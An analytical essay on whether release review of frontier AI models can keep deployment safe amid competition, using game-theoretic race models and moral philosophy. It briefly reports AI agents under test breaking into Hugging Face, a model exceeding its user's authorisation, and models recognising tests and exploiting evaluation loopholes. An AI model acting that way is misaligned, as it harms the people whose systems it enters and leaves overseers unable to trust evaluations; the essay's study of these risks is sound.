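# Can reviewing each AI release make deployment safe when developers compete?

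## What release review is and why its worth is disputed

A release makes a new or updated large AI model available to people outside the company that built it. Release review is the process by which the developer decides whether, when and with what safeguards each release goes ahead. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the time, all compete for customers. People who follow the industry disagree about whether careful review can keep the public safe under those conditions.

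Two decisions in autumn 2026 illustrate the disagreement. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what a user had authorised, or for how it reported its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which a company spokesperson called comparable to the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on key coding and cybersecurity tests (Khaleej Times, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, 2026). On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access to the model for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

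This episode supports only limited conclusions. Google was months late with a flagship model and had dropped an earlier one, Gemini 3.5 Pro, so it had its own reasons to ship. It also reviewed Argon. OpenAI's customers kept GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Still, the timing raises the question of how much holding back a model improves safety if a rival starts selling a comparable one fifteen days later.

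### How a review works

Reviews differ from company to company, though the documents that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 show much the same sequence.

The company's own staff usually get the model first. This internal deployment can be large. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*.

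Capability tests measure what damage a model could help someone do. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. In each area, OpenAI can rate a model High or, above that, Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, pairs these tests with threat modelling, in which staff work out who might do what harm and how. According to the results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two areas. OpenAI still released it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Under such a framework, a high level does not by itself forbid release, but the level determines how much protection the company must put around the model.

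Other tests examine how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Less than four weeks after publishing that figure, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it failed to stay within scope. A good score for one version evidently does not carry over to the next, and this is perhaps the best argument for reviewing every release.

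The company also red-teams the model, which means paying people to make it misbehave. They try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google used internal and external red teams and took part in a voluntary US government process for access before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. Bad results can lead a company to repair the model before release. OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse in GPT-6.2 and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, a repair that thezvi considers partial.

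Somebody then has to sign off on the release. Jain's account of GPT-6.1 gives some idea of what that involves, because it describes a trade-off rather than a single failed test. A model that keeps strictly to its authorisation may also give up too readily when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 gave up less readily than earlier models, but it strayed too far beyond its authorisation. No threshold settles a case like that, so the people who sign off have to use judgement.

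Approval may cover only part of the public. In a staged release, the developer gives access in steps, starting with few users or weaker versions. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity defenders and used their feedback to refine its safeguards. Argon reached the Gemini app in October for paying subscribers on two plans, as Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Argon* reported. After launch, Google monitors Argon's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, and stops it when necessary. If monitoring reveals a serious problem, a company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, because anyone can download the trained parameters.

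Reviewers can trust tests less than before, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Even without competition, a company would face this problem, although it could spend longer on it.

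### Two meanings of "safe"

A release review examines whether a particular model, with its safeguards, is safe in the narrow sense of causing no serious harm. This is close to the standard for responsible development in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which is met when most people would consider the risks tolerable given their severity and would accept the evidence for that judgment.

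The public cares about a wider standard, that the releases of all developers together cause no serious harm. A company can meet the narrow standard every time while the wider one fails, because someone planning a cyberattack needs only one capable, badly guarded model from any developer. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 kept whatever risk that model carried away from the public, but it did not affect Argon. Some harms are also not caused by any single release. Askell and colleagues mention reduced trust in online sources and widespread job loss, which might follow from many products that each looked acceptable to reviewers.

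Both meanings leave out harm that occurs before any release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

Much of the dispute over release review comes from people using "safe" in different senses. Someone who says companies can make their products safe may be right in the narrow sense without having shown anything about the wide one.

### Leaving it to the companies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks companies should manage the risks themselves and sees no need for the government to intervene first. "First and foremost, it is on them to make their products safe," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, adding that a company that can't should step aside for people who can. Bolt (2026) made the same point in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*,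 writing that AI companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down.

Sacks relies on legal liability as well as goodwill. In a Bloomberg interview relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he endorsed the view that AI companies bear product liability and may face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe technology. He would also accept limited standards for transparency and auditing, provided the auditors are truly independent. He described the industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. If he were right, care at those two companies would make most of the industry careful.

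The claim that there is a duopoly is the weakest part of this argument. Google released Argon within a month of the interview, and Meta announced a frontier model the day before. Sacks also told CBS News that if American companies paused all development, Chinese ones would "race ahead". A general pause is a much bigger step than delaying one model, but the reasoning is similar, and he does not explain why competition would prevent restraint between countries but not between companies.

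### Why rivals might cut corners together

Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, thought that review is worth doing and that competition can undermine it. They described a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting serves its own interest. If one company spends less on safety to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse, so the rivals cut their own safety spending to catch up. The companies end up in roughly the same relative positions, but with riskier products. Later authors have built formal models of this race to the bottom.

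A table for two companies, A and B, makes the logic easier to check. The numbers are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including revenue, reputation and its wish to avoid doing harm. Higher numbers are better.

| | B reviews in full | B cuts its review short |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews in full** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A cuts its review short** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

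A does better by cutting review whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B reviews in full, and 1 instead of 0 if B also cuts. B faces the same choice, so both cut and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both reviewed in full. This can happen even if neither developer is reckless or indifferent to harm.

The outcome depends on the 4, the payoff for cutting a review short while the other company reviews in full. Suppose it falls to 2, perhaps because customers leave a company whose model causes an accident. A now prefers to review in full if B does (3 against 2) and to cut its review short if B does (1 against 0), so its choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to review in full. If A puts that probability at *p*, a full review is worth 3*p* to A and a short one is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. A should review in full when *p* is above one half. If being the only careful company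 is less damaging, so that the 0 becomes 0.5, a probability above one third is enough.

Those changes correspond to conditions that Askell and colleagues say make cooperation more likely. They list five: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates when others do not, small gains from exploiting a cooperative rival, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. Audits could raise trust, for example, and liability could reduce the gain from cutting corners.

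The paper assumed that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, acknowledged research finding that latecomers often do better, and was presented as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. It also discussed why drug companies, which gain from speed as well, do not race to the bottom. The most plausible reason it gave was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

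That answer is a problem for Sacks, who relies on liability, because the paper gives several reasons to expect liability to work less well for AI. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Some of it is too diffuse to attribute to one company, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company responsible can pay. Buyers can also hardly judge how safe a model is.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for common safety standards across companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and then proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* explains that the legislation would let regulators block releases whose risks they judged unacceptable. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that such rules would burden new companies and protect established ones like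 Anthropic. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

### The case that restraint cannot last

A more pessimistic view is that review cannot work at all while developers are racing. An early 2025 essay by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, comes close to this view. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed a letter warning of an out-of-control race, and less than two years later the companies were racing harder than before. The essay explains this by arguing that incentives sometimes overwhelm moral constraints, and it describes such incentives at every level. Researchers do not want a competitor to beat them, employees would have to give up a great deal of money, companies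 want market share, and governments that might step in fear falling behind China.

The essay explains motives well, but it makes a rather loose argument about release review, which it does not discuss separately. It also does not judge whether rapid development is right or wrong. The word "sometimes" matters because competition does not make every act of restraint impossible. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 during what Bloomberg called a heated battle with Anthropic. A defender of the pessimistic view could reply that OpenAI gave up little, since the previous model stayed on sale and a replacement arrived seven weeks later.

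Broader evidence on voluntary measures is inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but this count is little evidence of whether the companies prevented any harm. Most risk management remained voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it law. In a foreword to the same report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with significant gaps in the evidence.

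The report contains one sign that reviews change what companies do. In 2025, several developers could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They added safeguards but still released the models. Extra safeguards take money and engineering time, but a long delay can put a company behind its competitors. The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, by Amodei's estimate, as Mathur reports it.

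## How separate release decisions add up

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The pessimistic view of release review relies on the argument that a company achieves nothing by holding back a model if a rival will release a comparable one anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the general form of this argument in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975).

Glover's main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover noticed that the same argument would excuse hired killers and torturers, since somebody else is always willing to do that work. He still thought the argument was hard to refute, especially on the consequentialist view he was defending, which is that acts should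 be judged by their results.

Glover rejected two quick answers. One is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover replied that a full description of the act must include that others would take the job anyway, and then the question leads back to the same answer. The other is to refuse on principle, as in Solzhenitsyn's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thought this could mean keeping oneself blameless while other people suffer as a result.

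Glover found it more promising to answer the scientist by counting the other effects of refusing. The scientist could do useful research instead. His refusal might lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover thought such side effects normally give good reasons to refuse, though they cannot guarantee that refusing is right. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job in sight might still do better to accept.

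In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined X and Y shooting a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither changes the outcome, because the other also shoots. Anyone who judges each act only by its own effects must conclude that neither X nor Y did wrong, which Parfit called absurd. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Two developers are in a similar position if either one's model would be enough to help the same attacker. On Parfit's view, neither can excuse its release by pointing to the other's.

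Parfit did think it can matter whether somebody else would act in your place. He wrote that if somebody else will certainly save one person's life, you should instead save another person's arm, which nobody else can save. This reasoning depends on certainty, and a developer rarely knows what a rival will release or when.

Petersson (2004) observes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that the case for judging acts in sets rests mainly on intuitions about examples like the two gunmen. Parfit himself later gave up this view. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough and unfinished draft, he wrote that the mistake had been his and that looking at single acts is enough, provided we judge them by what the agent had reason to expect. Suppose many people are causing some harm together, and one of them could hold back without losing anything, but this would achieve nothing unless enough others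 did the same. That person should hold back if there is any chance that enough others will. If holding back means giving something up, however, it can make things worse when nobody else joins in, so each person has to predict what the others will do, as companies A and B had to once they gained less from cutting corners.

The later view is more useful for judging releases. "Others will release it anyway" is a prediction, and its importance depends on how soon the others will release, how similar their models will be, and what would be lost by waiting.

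### What holding back is worth

The value of holding a model back can be written as a sum:

value of holding back = *hT* + *S* + *R* − *C*

Restraint is futile only if *hT* + *S* + *R* is no larger than *C*. Here *h* is the harm avoided per month, minus the good the model would have done, and *T* is the number of months until a rival releases a comparable model. *S* is the value of better safeguards that the developer builds while it waits, *R* is the effect on rivals' conduct, and *C* is the disadvantage of losing a lead. If others will release a comparable model anyway, then *T* is limited, but that doesn't settle the size of *h*, *S*, *R* or *C*.

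The length of *T* varies, and it can be measured for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Restraint matters less when *T* is short, but it can still be worthwhile, because a developer that waits only until a rival catches up also loses only a short lead. In an invented example, a model would do 2 units of harm a month and a month's lead is worth 1.5 units. If the rival needs three months, waiting avoids 6 units of harm and gives up 4.5 units of benefit, for a net gain of 1.5. If the rival needs half a month, waiting avoids 1 unit and gives up 0.75, for a net gain of 0.25. Parfit also warned against ignoring small benefits to very large numbers of people, and a popular model has many users.

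A shorter delay does not always cause a proportionally smaller loss. Glover distinguished harms and benefits that grow gradually from those with a sharp threshold, such as an election, where one vote can decide the result. Giving up part of a lead can also have a sharp threshold. If a large customer chooses its supplier during the two weeks in which a company holds back a release, the company may lose a year's business.

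The benefit of waiting also depends on whether the rival's model would cause the same harm. Waiting achieves little against an attacker who can switch to a badly guarded rival model. But a model that exceeds its user's authorisation, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in testing, harms its users, and a rival's release does not reproduce that harm unless the rival's model has the same fault. For this sort of problem, *S* can be large and the benefit of waiting can last longer than *T*.

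*R* is harder to estimate and may even be negative, since a rival could treat a pause as a chance to get ahead, or deliberately lower its own safety level to do so. Glover's discussion suggests why it could also be large. He wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He was writing about individuals, but companies watch each other too. He also described spirals, in which the number of people acting in some way changes how many others do. When people stop buying a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and still fewer people buy it. A race to the bottom and a race to the top would both be spirals. Glover admitted that we usually cannot tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will run. He thought most people's example has little influence, but that someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a great deal. A frontier developer's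 few competitors all follow its releases, so its position is closer to Russell's than to the obscure scientist's.

People often disagree about *C* because they count different things. Lost revenue is a cost to a company's shareholders, but for the public it is mostly a transfer to another company. A lost lead matters to the public mainly if the new leader is less careful. Developers have a motive to believe that their rivals are less careful than they are, though they can't all be right.

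### One mistaken approval is enough

Harmful releases could be too common even if developers did not compete and each wanted only what is best for the public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgment, the group takes harmful steps too often. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. It is not about AI, and one of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, and only one of them had to misjudge the consequences for it to happen.

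In this model, *N* agents each estimate the value of an action with some random error. If the action is harmful, each agent has probability *p* of making an error large enough for the action to look good. When the errors are independent, all the agents judge correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose six developers have comparable models that none of them should release. If each independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly approving its model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. With twelve developers it would be 72%. Whether such a model reaches the public depends on the most optimistic reviewer, so the group can often fail even when each reviewer is right nine times out of ten.

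The 47% figure assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. The probability would be only 10% if all six always made the same mistake, and 60% if their mistakes never coincided. Developers probably share some errors, since they use similar tests and sometimes the same outside evaluators, so 47% is probably too high. But shared errors do not make the reviewers any better. The expected number of wrong approvals is 0.6 in every case, and when all six developers make the same error, all six models come out together.

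Bostrom and colleagues considered several remedies. The simplest is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. If one developer has found a dangerous capability that the others missed, telling them may resolve the disagreement. But the information may be dangerous to spread, and well-informed people can still disagree.

Another remedy, which requires no communication, is for each agent to ask whether it would still act if it knew that its own estimate was the most favourable in the group. In one worked example, the value of the action and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1. An agent deciding alone should act when its estimate of the value is above zero, but with two agents each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four only if it exceeds 1. A developer following this advice would require a wider margin of safety as more companies became able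 to release a similar model.

Developers could also defer to the group, and the results would then depend greatly on the group's decision rule. The table gives the results for six developers, each with an independent 10% chance of misjudging any model.

| Rule for a release | A harmful model comes out | A good model stays back |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may go ahead | 47% | 0.0001% |
| At least four of the six must approve | 0.13% | 1.6% |
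| All six must approve | 0.0001% | 47% |

Requiring all six to approve lets the most cautious one decide, which almost eliminates harmful releases but blocks nearly half of the good ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and compare it to the UN Security Council veto, where one member can stop what all the others want. Deferring to the most cautious makes sense if releasing a harmful model is far worse than blocking a good one, as it might be for an open-weight model that nobody can recall. For a small update to a hosted model, majority approval seems better.

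The very low figures in the table also assume that the developers' errors are independent. If all six always made the same mistakes, every cell would be 10%, and voting would make no difference. Although independent errors are dangerous when each developer decides for itself, they are useful when the developers vote, so a group that defers to a vote has reason to keep its members' tests different.

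Such deference has worked at least once. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had first imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. They reply that we may remember the successes of such people better than the failures. The remedies also assume agents who care about the common good, which is a more serious difficulty for AI. The paper describes five nations voting on a climate project that one of them intends to carry out whatever the result, and some companies in a competitive industry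 might well behave like that nation.

### Small risks over many releases

Repeated releases create another problem, even for a developer with no rivals. Suppose each release has a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm, and the developer's reviewers consider that tolerable. Over 100 independent releases, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, even if every review was careful. To keep the total below 5%, the reviewers would have to limit the risk of each release to about 0.05%, a standard ten times stricter. They are unlikely to choose such a standard if they consider only one release at a time.

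Parfit made the same point about nuclear engineers. An engineer might think it reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail on a given day and cause a catastrophe. But with many reactors, each with many such components, that risk would soon be run a million times, and a catastrophe would follow fairly soon.

Releases by one company are not independent, because successive models share training methods, safeguards and staff. With the average risk fixed at 0.5%, the chance of at least one serious harm in 100 releases could be anywhere from 0.5%, if the harms all occurred together, to 50%, if they never overlapped. Uncertainty about the risk also changes this chance. Suppose the company does not know whether its methods are completely safe or give each release an independent 1% risk, and the two are equally likely. The average risk is still 0.5%, but the chance of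 at least one serious harm is about 32%, compared with 39% for independent releases with a known 0.5% risk. If the methods are the risky ones, the chance is 63%.

Other harms build up without any element of chance. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one villager's plate, he has plainly harmed someone. If each takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, yet together the bandits take all the food. Glover concluded that we should count each bandit as causing a fraction of the harm, not zero harm. Job losses and declining trust in online sources could build up in this way. A reviewer who asks only whether the next model will make a noticeable difference could approve every release that contributes to such a harm.

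### Learning from small harms

The 39% calculation assumes that nobody learns anything between the first release and the hundredth. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, releasing systems step by step and learning from their use, assumes the opposite. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden jump. If that were true, developers could only practise for the jump, and it made sense to treat early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. In that case, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

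One argument for gradual release is that real users reveal problems that testers miss, and the company can correct them while its systems are still fairly weak. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* adds that real-world use has led the company to write more nuanced policies against harmful behaviour. Another argument is that society needs time to adjust to more capable systems. If a developer released nothing until it had a very powerful model, the public would get no practice with weaker ones.

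If this is right, releasing a model has a safety benefit that companies should consider when deciding whether to wait, because waiting delays what they would learn. Suppose the first release has a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm and each release teaches the company enough to cut the next one's risk by a twentieth. Over 100 independent releases, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 9%, compared with 39% if the risk stayed constant. But more capable models can also do more damage. If each release is instead 2% riskier than the last, the chance rises to about 79%. The case for iterative deployment therefore depends on whether companies learn to reduce the risk faster than more capable models increase it.

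Developers can learn from small harms only if those harms come before large ones, somebody notices them, and the lessons apply to the next model. On the last condition, OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The lapse in GPT-6.1 supports this view. OpenAI also accepts that some models may one day be too risky for an ordinary release despite their benefits. It says it might then limit them to trusted users, or release tools that the model had developed but not the model itself.

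Companies also need time to learn from each release, and competition can shorten the interval between releases. If a company releases its next model before it understands how people misused the last one, it takes on the risk of another release without the lesson that was meant to justify that risk.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of Askell's 2019 paper, objected to how the company presented this case. He argued that its post subtly tips OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection is stronger because risk adds up across releases. A company will almost never find such evidence before releasing a model with a 0.5% risk of serious harm. If it withheld models only when it had that evidence, it could approve all 100 and face a 39% chance of serious harm.

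## Models and experiments of an AI race

How much care an AI developer can take without falling behind depends on what its rivals do, which depends partly on what they expect it to do. Game theorists analyze such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant would do better by changing only its own. Researchers have built game-theoretic models of AI races since at least 2013, and more recently they have run experiments to observe what people choose in simplified races.

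### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect these probabilities.

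A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here *e* is the team's enmity. At 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In a real company, release review would be one part of *s*, along with all its other safety measures that take time.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Its project would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower gets 1 − *e* when that happens, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

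*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, or 1 if Δ is at least *e*. The result in the paper is the same, and it applies to the top two teams in a race with any number of teams.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At that level, the follower's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would get 0.3 by staying behind and about 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake, and the winner would be no safer than before. If the enmity is only 0.2, the leader can be completely safe with the same lead. If the two teams are level, neither can take any precautions without being overtaken.

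A developer has room for careful review when its lead is large or when its rivals care little about who wins. The lead, Δ, is measured by how much safety a rival would have to give up to overtake. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are only a few months apart. Whether that is a large lead depends on how much time a rival could save by cutting safety work. A three-month lead is large if skipping every test would save two weeks, but small if it would save half a year. In the model, a developer therefore has more room for a review that takes a few weeks than for a safety programme that takes a year.

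Enmity, *e*, is harder to judge. It is presumably low for a company that expects to lose some sales to a rival, but higher for one that believes its rival is reckless and may cut its own precautions to keep that rival from winning.

The race in this model happens once and has one winner, whereas real developers release AI systems every few months, and the company in second place still has customers. That should put less pressure on developers at each release. But every team in the model suffers the full effects of a disaster it causes, while a real company may escape much of the harm it does to others, so it could be less careful than the model predicts.

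### What competitors know about each other

The formula min(1, Δ/*e*) holds only when every team knows every other team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that don't know even that. In all three cases, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means capability matters more than cutting corners.

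When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team lowers its level by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the teams choose that level, or full safety if it is above 1. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1.

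The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1 and the enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every case. But in the table, two teams that know everything run a lower risk than two teams that each know only their own capability. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that danger grows the more the teams know about each other. The exception, which occurs at low enmity and low μ, is noted in the body of the paper. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the order reverses, and the risk is 33% when each of two teams knows only its own capability and 42% when both know everything.

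This need not conflict with the advice of Bostrom and colleagues that developers should share what they know before anyone acts. They meant evidence about whether an action is harmful, whereas Armstrong's teams learn how close their rivals are. A company can in principle share evidence of harm without showing rivals how close they are, but a system card reveals some of both because it reports capability scores alongside dangers.

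In later models, competitors can also check on each other. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this verification removes the pressure to race while everyone is still far from artificial general intelligence. Near the end of the race, however, a competitor that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. The paper recommends combining verification with some way of sharing the prize.

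*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) attributes the danger to secrecy. In its model, firms have agreed on a pace, but each sees the other's progress only after a lag, when internal capabilities reach the public. A longer lag lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries similarly. The follower's window for responding is the time needed to catch up minus the implementation delay, so quick detection is valuable.

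These results are compatible. Knowing that a rival is close can frighten a competitor that isn't bound by an agreement, but parties to an agreement need information to enforce it. The lag also complicates release review. If a company holds a model back but keeps using it internally and building on it, its public products fall further behind its internal models. A long review could then make an agreement on pacing harder to keep, unless outsiders can see the company's internal work.

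### The number of competitors

In the table above, the risk is higher with five teams than with two, regardless of what the teams know. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 working paper, described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each believes that being first to artificial general intelligence is enormously valuable. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed.

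In the model, firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching the goal has become negative. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about the dangers of AI while spending billions on it. Under the model, such executives also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since common rules would relieve them of the pressure to keep up.

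Limiting what firms can spend does not always improve safety. When only a few firms compete, giving them more resources can make them safer, because they can then invest in precautions as well as speed. A publicly funded project that puts safety first could also make private firms more cautious.

The effect of adding teams depends on the assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, their formula gives a risk of 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. Frontier developers do not fit that case well, because they follow each other's releases and test scores closely.

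All these comparisons also omit benefits other than safety that an additional competitor might bring the public, such as lower prices. The case for fewer developers would need to weigh those benefits against the risk.

### A race to release first

Most of these models concern who builds a technology first, but release review concerns when a company puts it on sale. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models the choice of when to release. In the model, two firms develop similar products whose quality rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The first to release gets a market share of α, which is more than half, and the other gets the rest. Both firms prefer to earn money sooner.

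In Qi's main example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market, and quality approaches a maximum of 1. A monopolist would release at time 2.40 (the units do not correspond to months or years), when quality is about 0.91. A planner who also counts harm to the public would wait until 2.64. But a firm worried that its rival will go first would release at 0.38, when quality is only about 0.32. Competition accounts for nearly all of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64, since a monopolist would wait almost as long as the planner.

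That conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that quality and safety are the same thing. In the model, harm falls steadily as the product improves, and a perfect product does none. This fits a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes as its developer works on it, but not an AI system that gets better at cyberattacks. In that case, a monopolist that waited to improve its product could release something more dangerous.

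The paper is a single-author preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete", and parts of its analysis do not hold up. Qi states that both firms release at time 0.38. But under the paper's own payoffs, a firm that expects its rival to release then would earn about 0.15 by releasing at the same time and about 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. One firm should therefore release early and the other late, which weakens Qi's claim that a cluster of frontier releases in November 2025 confirmed the model.

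Qi's most striking claim is that a compulsory waiting period makes products worse. The regulator freezes the product when the firm announces it, so firms supposedly announce earlier, with less finished work. But a fixed wait reduces every payoff in the model by the same proportion, whichever firm announces first, so it gives neither firm a reason to announce earlier. The safer conclusion is that waiting does not improve a frozen product, and that a review period helps only if the firm can use it to find and repair faults or to decide not to release.

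The model is more useful for studying promises to wait. If both firms wait until 2.40, each earns about 0.36. A firm that breaks the promise and releases just before the other earns about 0.50, and the other earns 0.21. Both would like to wait, but merely announcing that they will changes nothing. Qi finds that commitments help only when others can see and punish a breach. Cooperation is easier when being first matters less and when firms are patient. Qi also finds that firms shorten a staged release when the advantage of being first is larger.

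### Promises, trust and warnings

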